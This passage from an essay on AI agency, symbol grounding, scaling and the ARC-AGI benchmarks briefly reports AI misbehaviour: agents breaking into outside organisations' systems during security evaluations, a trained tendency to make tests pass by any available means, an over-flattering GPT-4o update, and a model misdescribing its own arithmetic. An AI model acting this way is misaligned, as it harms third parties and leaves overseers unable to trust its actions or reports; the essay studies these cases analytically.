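Most people, then, seem to have only an inherited connection between a name and the thing it refers to. Floridi and colleagues have a stronger case about the capacity to create new connections. Ruth can point at a stray cat and call it Gerald. A text-only model could name a number it had just calculated, but it couldn't name a cat that nobody had told it about.

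### How a network connects a word with a scene

A network with some source of information besides ordinary text might make new connections. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied how this could work by training small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what was happening at the time. Each word had one token in the notes and another in speech. The tokens for "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different as those for "book" and "train", so the network had to learn any connection between them.

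The researchers tested 100 common nouns in ten contexts each. For example, a note might record that a child asked for a new book. The child then says "I love this", and the network predicts the next word. The researchers measured the surprisal of the spoken word "book", which is the negative logarithm of its probability, and compared it with the surprisal when the note mentioned one of the other 99 nouns instead. The matching note made the word easier to predict in transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer type of network, but hardly at all in LSTMs, an older type. How often the noun's tokens in the note and in speech had occurred near each other explained part of the effect early in training, but less of it later, even as the effect grew.

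Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of a 12-layer transformer that were responsible. An attention head is a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. By the end of training, they found an average of about seven heads, mostly in the middle layers, that carried information from the word in the note to the position just before the spoken word. Switching these heads off raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. If surprisal was measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, losing the seven or so heads cut the typical probability of the right word by more than half.

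Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the experiment connects one symbol with another, because the notes are also made of words. They therefore repeated it with photographs, which they encoded with a vision network that had never been trained on text. At the end of training, surprisal was 7.69 with all heads working. It rose to 8.96 when they disabled the heads that carried information from the pictured object, and to 8.11 when they disabled the same number of random heads.

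Coelho Mollo and Millière would call this sensorimotor grounding, and Floridi and colleagues would say that a photograph is another representation. But the experiment shows that a network can develop a route from the pictured object to the word without anyone designing it, and that the network relies on that route. It is less clear how far this applies to large models. Wu and colleagues found many heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much larger model from 2023, but they describe systematic tests at that scale as an open challenge.

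### Which concepts text conveys worst

A word can refer to something even if the speaker's concept of it is thin, as Ruth's concept of Ulaanbaatar is. Researchers have measured how thin language models' concepts are by comparing the models' judgements of words with people's. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) tested models that had learned from language alone or from language and images, including GPT-4. Language alone seemed enough for models to match people's judgements of emotion, salience and how easily one can picture a thing. The models' judgements differed noticeably from people's on features to do with the senses and bodily movement.

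Xu and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2025. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), they compared models with the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, two large collections of people's ratings of words. Agreement was strong on ratings unrelated to the senses or movement, and weaker on sensory and motor ratings. This fits the modest version of Browning and LeCun's argument, that text is a poor source for some kinds of knowledge. The gap isn't total, since another study found that language models can approximate people's sensorimotor ratings. The ratings also don't show whether a model's words refer to things. Someone with no sense of smell would probably rate scents oddly, but their word "rose" would still refer to roses.

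*The Grounding Gap* tested 21 newer models, including leading commercial ones. It used a different method, in which people or models list the properties that a concept brings to mind, so its results don't show how these models would do on the earlier ratings. It concentrated on abstract concepts, for which people often mention sensations, feelings and social situations. For example, someone asked about freedom might mention the wind in her hair. The models' answers differed from people's consistently and by a large margin.

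This is surprising if text conveys everything except sensory information well, because abstract concepts should then be easier for a model than concrete ones. People's abstract concepts may depend more on experience than they appear to. But developers also train chatbots to give informative answers, and a chatbot may list what a dictionary would include because raters preferred that. The researchers examined the activations of Google's Gemma models and found some internal features that corresponded to sensation, inner states and social life. The models may therefore have more of this information than they use when asked for a list.

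## What agency requires and whether AI agents have it

Critics who say that language models lack agency often mean that the models only reply when asked. That could be true even if the models' words refer to real things. Whether the critics are right depends on what counts as agency and on which system they mean, so this section applies each definition to the same two cases. The first is a bare text model that receives a prompt, returns a reply and stops. The second is an AI agent, a language model in a harness, that is repairing the software of an online shop. The shop has been charging some customers twice, and a developer describes the fault to the agent in the morning. The agent searches the code, reproduces the fault and writes a repair. It then finds that the repair has broken refunds and tries another. A skilled programmer would need a working day to do the same.

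### Agency by degrees

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* rates systems on five dimensions instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The table shows the ratings for the two cases. Those for the shop agent are derived from his criteria, because he doesn't discuss such a system at length.

| Dimension | What it requires | Bare text model | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some state in many situations, despite disturbances | Minimal, with accurate prediction as the goal | Yes, since it tries again when a repair fails |
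| Autonomy | Becoming and staying active without anyone's intervention | None, since it waits for a prompt | Partial, since it continues alone once started |
| Efficacy | Changing things without a person in between | None, since somebody must act on its text | Some, since it changes files and runs programs |
| Planning | Doing something now because it makes a later success possible | Little | Yes, since it reproduces the fault before repairing it |
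| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Not shown | Disputed |

On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The shop agent therefore has more agency than the bare model. But there may be no answer to whether it has more agency than a cat, because a cat can't plan a day's programming, yet it starts its own activities and acquires new preferences over its life.

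Some of the verdicts are open to doubt. Dung attributes a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict or explain its behaviour. He thinks this is true of a large text model but not of a pocket calculator, because a calculator doesn't keep seeking out any particular state. But a bare text model doesn't clearly seek one out either. It calculates probabilities from its input and does nothing to make its predictions come true. The shop agent much more clearly has a goal. If somebody renamed a file it needed, we could predict from its goal that it would look for the new name, without knowing how.

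Whether a system is autonomous depends on what counts as starting by oneself. Dung credits the computer-controlled characters in video games with some autonomy because they act without being prompted, but a person still has to start the game. The relevant measure is presumably how much a system does after someone starts it, and the shop agent may take hundreds of steps after a single message. Dung also rates influence on a virtual environment below influence on the physical world. This makes little sense for the shop agent, whose mistakes could cost thousands of people money.

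Goal-directedness also has a more demanding form, which Dung contrasts with habit. A creature of habit has learned which actions tend to go well in which situations, while a creature with goal-directed control chooses by representing what each action would lead to and how valuable that result would be. Psychologists can distinguish the two by making the result of an action worthless. They train a rat to press a lever for a certain food, then separately make it dislike the food. The next time it sees the lever, a rat that was pressing to get the food presses less, while one that was pressing out of habit carries on.

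One could test the shop agent similarly by telling it at noon that the shop will switch payment systems that evening. An agent that kept repairing the old code would resemble the rat with the habit. We would learn more from this test than from a finished repair, which a sufficiently well-trained habit could also produce.

### Who is acting?

In her reply to Floridi, van Lier argues that he has picked out the wrong agent. ChatGPT doesn't produce a meaningful text by itself, because a user has to write the prompt, judge the reply and ask for changes. The text is therefore the work of a collaborative agent made up of a person and a model. Since the person is intelligent, nobody has yet separated agency from intelligence. She borrows the idea of a collaborative agent from Sven Nyholm, who used it for automated cars and weapons that operate under human supervision.

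This describes the bare model well, but the shop agent less well. The developer sends one message in the morning and inspects the work in the evening, and she may not understand the repair. The argument also risks denying agency to people who work under supervision. A builder follows a client's instructions, and the client decides whether to accept the new kitchen, but the builder still acts all day. Supervision shows that two parties do something together, but one of them can also do something alone. Van Lier concedes that the model can generate text without understanding, which is a large part of what Floridi claims.

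Van Lier also objects that Floridi's concept of an agent is too broad, and she wants one that separates agents from mere causes. The 2004 paper by Floridi and Sanders starts from a definition that covers earthquakes as well as people, because both change their surroundings. The paper's further conditions would exclude earthquakes, which don't adapt the rules they follow, but would still include a learning thermostat.

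Van Lier takes her account of agency from Helen Steward, who holds that agents settle things. A hungry animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat, which way to go and how fast. What an agent can settle depends on what kind of thing it is, on its surroundings and, van Lier adds, on its personal history. These factors produce stable patterns of behaviour, but the agent can always depart from them, as when a friend who has always ordered soup orders fish.

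Van Lier leaves open whether language models qualify. Their outputs are patterned but unpredictable because they sample at random from likely tokens, but so are the rolls of a loaded die. She asks whether a model can settle anything without a prompt, or choose not to reply. The shop agent has a stronger case because it determines how to carry out the repair and can stop to ask the developer a question.

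One might object that the agent's training and some random numbers really settle these things, but one could say much the same about an animal's genes and nerve cells. Van Lier leaves this objection unanswered and proposes to call a system an agent if things appear to be up to it. Her definition is therefore more generous than it first seems, and the shop agent arguably meets it already.

### Having something to lose

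Other philosophers hold that appearing to be an agent, however convincingly, is not enough to be one. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) require three things of an agent. It must produce or at least sustain itself, its norms must come from what it needs to continue existing, and it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its membrane and chemistry, which make sugar good for it and certain poisons bad. It also moves itself towards the sugar rather than drifting there on a current.

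ChatGPT fails the first two conditions. Engineers keep it running, and its standard of success came from a training procedure they chose. It partly meets the third when a harness lets it write plans that guide its later steps. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. The shop agent has such notes, but it is no worse off if every repair fails, even though the customers lose money and the developer may lose her job.

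Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, make a similar argument about language. People speak as part of something they are doing together, and each remark deals with one difficulty while creating others. For example, a job candidate who admits a weakness has answered the question but may now have to rescue her chances. They conclude that a language model can't be a linguistic agent in the way people are, because it has no body, doesn't take part in the shared activity and has nothing at risk. This goes further than Browning and LeCun, who pointed out that a chatbot has no reputation to defend. In Birhane and McGann's view, playing with a baby who can't yet talk is closer to the simplest form of language than producing a grammatical sentence is.

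On the view that agency requires something to lose, a goal belongs to a system only if the system has something at stake in it. But people often pursue goals that endanger them, as when a woman enters a burning house to save a stranger. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this because they allow norms to come from a self-sustaining network of habits as well as from metabolism, so on their account the woman acts to remain the person she is.

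Once norms can come from something other than metabolism, however, it is less clear why software can't have them. Suppose the shop agent had to pay for its own computing with the fees it earned, and stopped running when the money ran out. Its work would then help sustain it. If that still isn't enough, the problem must be that the agent doesn't build itself, but it is hard to say how building itself would make it more of an agent when it repairs the code. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves don't rule out that some digital system could one day be an agent.

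They also cite ChatGPT's failure to detect its mistakes unless somebody asks about them. This was reasonable evidence about chatbots, but an agent that tests its own repairs does detect some of its mistakes.

### Acting for reasons

Dung's last dimension, acting for reasons, is closest to what this debate calls intentional agency. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. Its internal states count as beliefs if they combine flexibly with one another and with different goals, and change in response to evidence. He thinks these conditions are sufficient but leaves open whether all of them are necessary. He admits that leaving consciousness out of them is controversial.

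The shop agent might write that it will leave the refund code alone because no test covers it. An hour later it might read this note and decide the reason no longer holds. This looks like reflection, but the note may not be what guided the agent.

Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* describes a well-known test from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that has the same problem. On Anscombe's view, people act intentionally when they can say why they are doing something. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any action, including one it never took. To find out whether a stated reason is the real one, we would have to change the circumstances. If somebody added tests for the refund code and the agent still avoided it, the lack of tests probably wasn't the reason.

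### Whose goals are they?

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two co-authors suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. The chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and finally names an object that fits its answers. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, a chatbot that says it wants to live may be producing what a character would say, and a different prompt could bring out a character who doesn't care about living.

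The shop agent's goal is more stable, because the developer's message stays in its input all day. But if somebody replaced that message at noon with an order to undo the morning's work, the agent might well obey without asking why, whereas an employee would at least be puzzled. This suggests that the goal depends more on the message than on the agent.

Playing a role doesn't make the results any less real, though. Unlike an actor playing a surgeon, who doesn't operate on anyone, a model playing a programmer really changes the program. Shanahan and his co-authors accept that a system with access to tools could do real harm while playing a part. So the role-play view is a reason to doubt that the agent has goals of its own, but not that it pursues goals. The view is also less convincing if training has given a model a tendency that persists in every role, such as making tests pass by any available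 means, because it would be odd to attribute that tendency only to the character.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also distinguish pursuing a goal from choosing it. In a July 2026 update, they say that people still set most of AI agents' final goals, while the agents form intermediate goals and carry out plans. They don't consider this essential to agency, since people and other animals revise their final goals too. An agent can also act for reasons when someone else gives it a goal. A programmer who repairs the shop's software because her employer asked her to is still an intentional agent, although she also has her own reasons for complying.

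Sociologists also ask who decides what counts as an agent. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency emerges from social interactions in which people hold one another to account, rather than belonging to an individual alone, and that it can vary with the observer or the legal setting. Suppose the shop agent's repair charges every customer three times. The shop may say that the agent made a mistake, which treats the software as something that can take the blame, while a court may treat the agent as a tool that the shop failed to check. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies have an incentive to encourage the first description because it shifts blame away from them.

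This is a plausible account of how people assign responsibility, but it leaves out part of what they mean by agency. The court's decision doesn't change the agent's ability to recover from a failed repair. People can also be wrong about what they hold to account. Medieval courts sometimes put pigs on trial, but few of us think the trials made the pigs responsible.

### What behaviour can reveal

Wong says a researcher can investigate whether a system is an agent by looking for the right internal organisation, like a physiologist, or by observing what the system does, like a biologist studying a new species. He thinks neither is enough, because people who look inside tend to require whatever they have found in humans and animals, and people who only observe tend to see agents everywhere. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people attribute agency even to moving geometric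 shapes.

Wong applied both approaches to ChatGPT, with mixed results. He thought its reinforcement learning gave it goals in some sense. But it had done poorly on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require abstract reasoning, so he doubted that its fluent conversation relied on the more specific abilities that a person's would. His evidence dates from 2024 and earlier, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% on the original version. This removes one of his reasons for doubt but leaves another, that nobody properly understands how the architecture produces the behaviour.

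He also doubts that "agent benchmarks" measure agency. Their tasks, such as planning a trip, would involve agency if a person did them, but may not when a language model does. One response is to measure something more specific, as Tom Everitt and his colleagues did in 2025 when they tested how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They estimated each model's abilities from parts of a task, then compared its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should make possible.

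A model that can measure a block accurately and pick the largest of six numbers should be able to find the tallest of six blocks. If it measures two of them and guesses, it has the ability but lacks goal-directedness in this sense. Everitt and his colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on gathering information, thinking a problem through and carrying out a plan. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Each model's level of goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its success rate, and prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect.

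These results make it reasonable to treat goal-directedness as a real and measurable feature of language models. However, a model might score low because combining several steps is difficult, even if it is pursuing the goal as well as it can. The measure is also relative to ability, so a thermostat could in principle get a perfect score by making full use of the little it can do. And since the experimenters supplied the goals, the results don't show whether the models had any of their own.

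### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It gives an agent tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for each one. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs, the chance that the agent succeeds is roughly

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

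where *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 16 hours and *k* equal to 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 67% of eight-hour tasks. The hours are those a person would need, so a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the agent works for 16 hours.

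METR's estimates rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Recent systems could therefore complete a day-long task like the shop repair, though success is far from certain. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for some recent models by up to a fifth. In May, it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because METR needs a clear way to score them.

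Long tasks can provide evidence about goals as well as skill. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a cook who gets 98% of a recipe right and still ends up with eggshells in the mixture and the cake in the fridge. Suppose a repair takes 200 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects itself would succeed in only about 2% of attempts (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). To succeed half the time without corrections, it could make only about one mistake in every 290 steps. An agent that succeeds more often than its rate of mistakes should allow must be noticing mistakes and returning to its goal, which is close to what Dung means by goal-directedness. A record of the agent's steps could show whether this is happening, but a time horizon alone doesn't.

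Success on long tasks is strong evidence of minimal agency, at least for the whole system of model and harness. That system responds to its surroundings, continues without further prompting and changes its approach after a failure. But success is almost no evidence of whether the agent maintains itself or acts for reasons of its own. If an agent that cares about a shop's customers and one that cares about nothing repair the shop's software equally well, we can't tell from the repair which one cares.

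Unexpected behaviour doesn't necessarily show that an agent has goals of its own, because an agent may exceed its instructions while pursuing the goal it was given. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during security evaluations, although those organisations were not part of the assigned tasks. Such incidents show that agents can choose intermediate goals that nobody approved, but not that their final goals are their own. If an agent pursued the same unassigned goal across many different tasks, even when this made it less successful at them, that would be stronger evidence.

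### Can a system plan without intelligence?

Floridi claims that agency no longer needs intelligence. This is easy to accept for a thermostat or for Menace, the matchbox machine, but harder for the shop agent, which has to work out what might be causing the fault, predict what a change will do and revise its plan when the prediction fails.

Chai and Railton think that agency and intelligence develop together. Their account of agency includes representing one's surroundings, expecting certain results from possible actions, and learning when the results differ, so every action is also an experiment. They argue that intelligence evolved in animals because agents that learned from their actions could solve more problems. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it learned better with less human input.

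The argument suggests that a system can't get far in pursuing complicated goals without some ability to solve problems. The theorem on general agents also supports this, since it implies that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals has learned a model that predicts its surroundings. The argument doesn't prove that agency always requires intelligence, and Chai and Railton count a robotic vacuum cleaner as a simple agent. Agency and intelligence also don't have to develop in the same order in every system. Language models learned to answer difficult questions from text before developers gave them tools to act with.

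Floridi could maintain his separation of agency from intelligence by replying that intelligence requires understanding, so solving problems isn't enough. But a system could then diagnose an unfamiliar fault, choose intermediate goals and change a failing plan without any intelligence, and "intelligence" would no longer describe much of what people normally use the word to explain. His claim is more convincing if it is about intentional agency or conscious understanding, since the shop agent's success requires neither.

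Barandiaran and Almendros reverse Floridi's description and call language models collective intelligence without agency. The intelligence comes from the many people who wrote the training text, and the model makes it available. This description fits the bare text model rather well. Most of the shop agent's knowledge of payment software also comes from those writers, but none of them had seen this shop's fault. The agent had to find the fault by running the program and comparing the results with what it expected, so at least part of the intelligence in the repair came from acting.

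## What scaling has and has not supplied

In 2022 no language model could have done the shop agent's day of work. Since then developers have scaled models, which means enlarging a model, its training text and its computation while keeping the same kind of training. They have also changed the training, lengthened the text a model can take in and connected models to other programs. Many people credit the improvement to scaling, but nobody can say whether scale supplies what Browning, LeCun and Floridi found missing without separating its effects from those of the other changes.

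### What a scaling law predicts

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the average penalty per token, *L*:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Their estimates were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the penalty that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody's next word is completely predictable.

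The formula gives a penalty of about 2.00 for a model of GPT-3's size, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. With ten times as many of both, the penalty falls to 1.85. This is about equivalent to narrowing the next token from 7.4 equally likely options to 6.4. Training the larger model would take roughly a hundred times as much computation.

The formula does not predict which abilities come with the lower penalty. Correctly naming the murderer in the detective novel, for example, would lower the average by only about 0.00002, so two models could have almost the same *L* even if only one could follow a plot.

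Test scores can also jump while *L* falls smoothly. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will get a ten-digit answer completely right in about 11% of cases. At 95% per digit, the figure is about 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because tests are scored this way, with no credit for a nearly correct answer.

Lower prediction error alone brought little progress on ARC-AGI-1, a well-known test from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, which takes people about 30 seconds. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the newest base models, which answer without working through the problem first, still did poorly in March 2026. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which had learned through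 reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

The foundation concludes that base models can only memorise and interpolate. The scores don't justify that conclusion, since a person who had to answer at a glance would also do badly. Reasoning models are also built from base models, so scale may be necessary for their success but not sufficient.

### What became of the critics' examples

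Long division is no longer a good example of what language models can't do. In 2022, models usually had to start writing the answer immediately. That year, researchers found that models did better when a prompt led them to write out the intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning later made this routine. A model with tools can also do the division by running code. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* credited its GPT-5.6 Sol model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. This is a company's claim about its own product, and proving theorems isn't the same as dividing reliably. Still, new training and tools seem to have done more than scale alone to fix the failure at long division.

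The gap between explaining and doing is harder to dismiss. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The explanation was correct as a method of addition but didn't describe what the model had done. People often misdescribe their own thinking too, so this is weak evidence that the failing is specific to machines.

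Longer context has dealt with most of the complaint about memory. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. In November 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 published a ranking of models based on users' blind votes (*AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). It listed a limit of a million tokens, enough for *War and Peace*, for nine of the top ten. Adding weights alone would not have raised this limit. However, OpenAI notes that a fuller context window can slightly impair performance.

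Models' tendency to accept contradictions has been harder to fix. A longer context window helps if the contradicted remark would otherwise have dropped out of the model's input, but not if the model has the remark and fails to use it. In 2025 Philippe Laban and his colleagues simulated conversations in which a user gave instructions over several messages instead of all at once. The performance of 15 models fell by an average of 39%, even though the conversations fit within their context windows. The drop occurred largely because the models made assumptions early on and then relied on them too heavily.

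Reinforcement learning can make models more willing to agree with whatever a user says. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Both cases involve models more than a year old, but they give little reason to think that scale or memory alone would fix the problem.

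Floridi's riddle about Laura's mother's only daughter is now nearly useless as a test, because it has been in print since 2023 and a model could have trained on a discussion of it. Unpublished puzzles that require several steps are better evidence. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, often require applying several rules in sequence, and people take about five minutes on each. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4%. Reasoning before answering seems to have mattered most here, as it did on the earlier puzzles.

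Invented references have become less common partly because developers trained models to admit ignorance. In September 2025 OpenAI published results for two small models on a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered no more questions correctly than the older one, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers. Floridi and colleagues' definition counts every refusal as sound, so by that definition the newer model hallucinated much less, even though it had gained no experience of the world. OpenAI argued that most tests encourage models to make up answers, because a guess might earn a point while "I don't know" never does. A search tool also lets a model look for a reference before citing it, although the model can still misreport what it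 finds.

### Tests that developers can't simply train for

A critic might reply that developers repair whichever failures become famous. The designers of ARC-AGI tried to prevent this by keeping the scored puzzles private and making each one different. But a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, as ARC puzzles do, although the prompt had mentioned neither this code nor the test. The model had evidently been trained on material about ARC, which makes its high scores on these puzzles less impressive but doesn't show that it had memorised any answers.

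The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a square. The games come with no explanation of the rules or the aim and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, half of which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

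The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a typical successful human needed *h* actions to finish a level and the model needed *a*, the model's score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore gets 25% for a level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model that finished only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as the human on each, would score 0.25 × 6/15, or 10%.

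The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level, so a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

These are some of the official scores, all without the model's private reasoning carried over from one move to the next:

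| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

It is unclear how much of this rise came from scale. According to The Decoder, Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain, and the site suggests that selected training data and reinforcement learning may have contributed.

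### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses. Astra scored at best 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write in its replies. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part.

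OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. In the official tests, the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the model could also no longer see its oldest moves, much like the 2022 system that started over when something was too many steps back. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

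Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so the difference between its two scores can't be due to scale. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". But the headline goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with much the same memory settings, so Astra must also have been much better at playing the games.

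The standard harness is useful for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same conditions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report written before the games came out, also listed memory among the abilities they would require. But the human testers didn't forget their thoughts after every move, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. François Chollet, who designed the tests, told The Decoder that he accepts different settings for different companies if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

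With the adapter, Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games, and acknowledges that this didn't happen. The best result also leaves almost no room to measure improvement in newer models, such as the GPT-6.2 Astra that IT之家 listed in November.

Astra's notes are relevant to the dispute about world models because they recorded where objects were, what each control did and the order in which to act. In another test, where Astra could run code, it wrote programs for a maze game that modelled the moving guards, and it compared its predictions with what happened. This is a model that predicts the results of actions, which LeCun says planning requires. Part of it was written down in notes and code, though, so it doesn't show whether the network's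 activations contain an equally coherent model. The games were private, but Astra could still have practised on similar ones in training.

### Physical and spatial reasoning

These games suit a system that works with language, because they have distinct objects, a few colours and fixed rules, and nothing moves until the player acts. Someone who accepts Browning and LeCun's view of the strengths of language might therefore have expected language models to master ARC-AGI-3 long before they could judge how a pile of wet stones will slide. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

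A test closer to LeCun's concern is IntPhys 2, which Meta released in June 2025, while he still worked there. It uses computer-generated videos in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanish behind a screen. Most of the models tested did no better than guessing, while people were almost always right. This suggests that training on images and video hadn't given those models a basic understanding of how objects behave. Those models are now several generations old, so current ones may have narrowed the gap.

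### What would test the claim about language alone?

Leading models now train on images as well as text, so Astra's success can't refute the 2022 claim about systems trained on language alone. It can't confirm the claim either, because the success may be due to reinforcement learning, greater scale or longer memory rather than to the images.

The essay's examples are easier to test, because text-only models still exist. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was not trained on images, but it did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. So the failure at long division never showed that text was too poor a source. R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, so its results are weaker evidence of what predicting text can achieve by itself.

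A proper test of the general claim would compare two models with the same design, text and computation, one of which was also trained on video. Researchers could ask both to predict in words how an oddly shaped object will fall. They would have to repeat the test at several model sizes to see whether the gap between the two shrinks as the models grow, which would count against "never", or stays the same, which would support it. Chalmers reported a comparison of two versions of GPT-4, but it was only a small step toward such a test.

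### Claims that no score could refute

Some of the critics' claims depend on how one defines understanding or intelligence, which no test result can settle. Floridi, for instance, can describe Astra's victories as further examples of successful action without intelligence. The foundation behind ARC-AGI defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so by that definition the same victories are evidence of intelligence, at least in these games.

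This isn't necessarily a fault. Whether a chatbot has anything to lose in a conversation depends on its situation, not its test score, and people can settle that by looking at how it is built and used. A claim about what the word "understanding" means needs an argument, as does a claim about what makes a promise binding.

It becomes a fault when someone uses failures as evidence for a claim but won't let successes count against it. Let *H* be the claim that ChatGPT understands nothing, *F* the event that it fails a riddle and *S* the event that it succeeds. Probability theory requires that

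*P*(*H*) = *P*(*F*) *P*(*H* | *F*) + *P*(*S*) *P*(*H* | *S*)

Suppose a reader is 60% confident in *H* and thinks failure and success equally likely. If a failure would raise her confidence to 70%, a success must lower it to 50%, because the two have to average 60%.

The effects needn't be equal, however. If she thought there was only a one in ten chance that ChatGPT would fail such an easy riddle, a failure could raise her confidence to 90% while a success lowered it only to about 57%. So Floridi can reasonably give more weight to a silly mistake than to a correct answer. But each success must still lower her confidence somewhat, and hundreds of successes on new and harder problems could lower it a lot. Floridi can avoid this by resting his claim entirely on what understanding means, but then the riddle about Laura only illustrates the claim.

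## Other ways to supply what is missing

Some of the critics' claims predict what a system will be unable to do, and researchers have tried to supply the missing abilities by means other than scale. Most of their proposals change what a system learns from, for example by training it on the results of its own attempts, on video or on the movements of a robot. Others leave the network unchanged and connect it to something else, such as a file of notes or a program that checks proofs.

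### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results mainly addresses agency, because it rewards results. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem whose answer the developers know, and two of them are right. Each right solution scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models, each solution then gets the value

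*A* = (score − average) / standard deviation

which is about +1.7 for the right solutions and −0.6 for the wrong ones. Training makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

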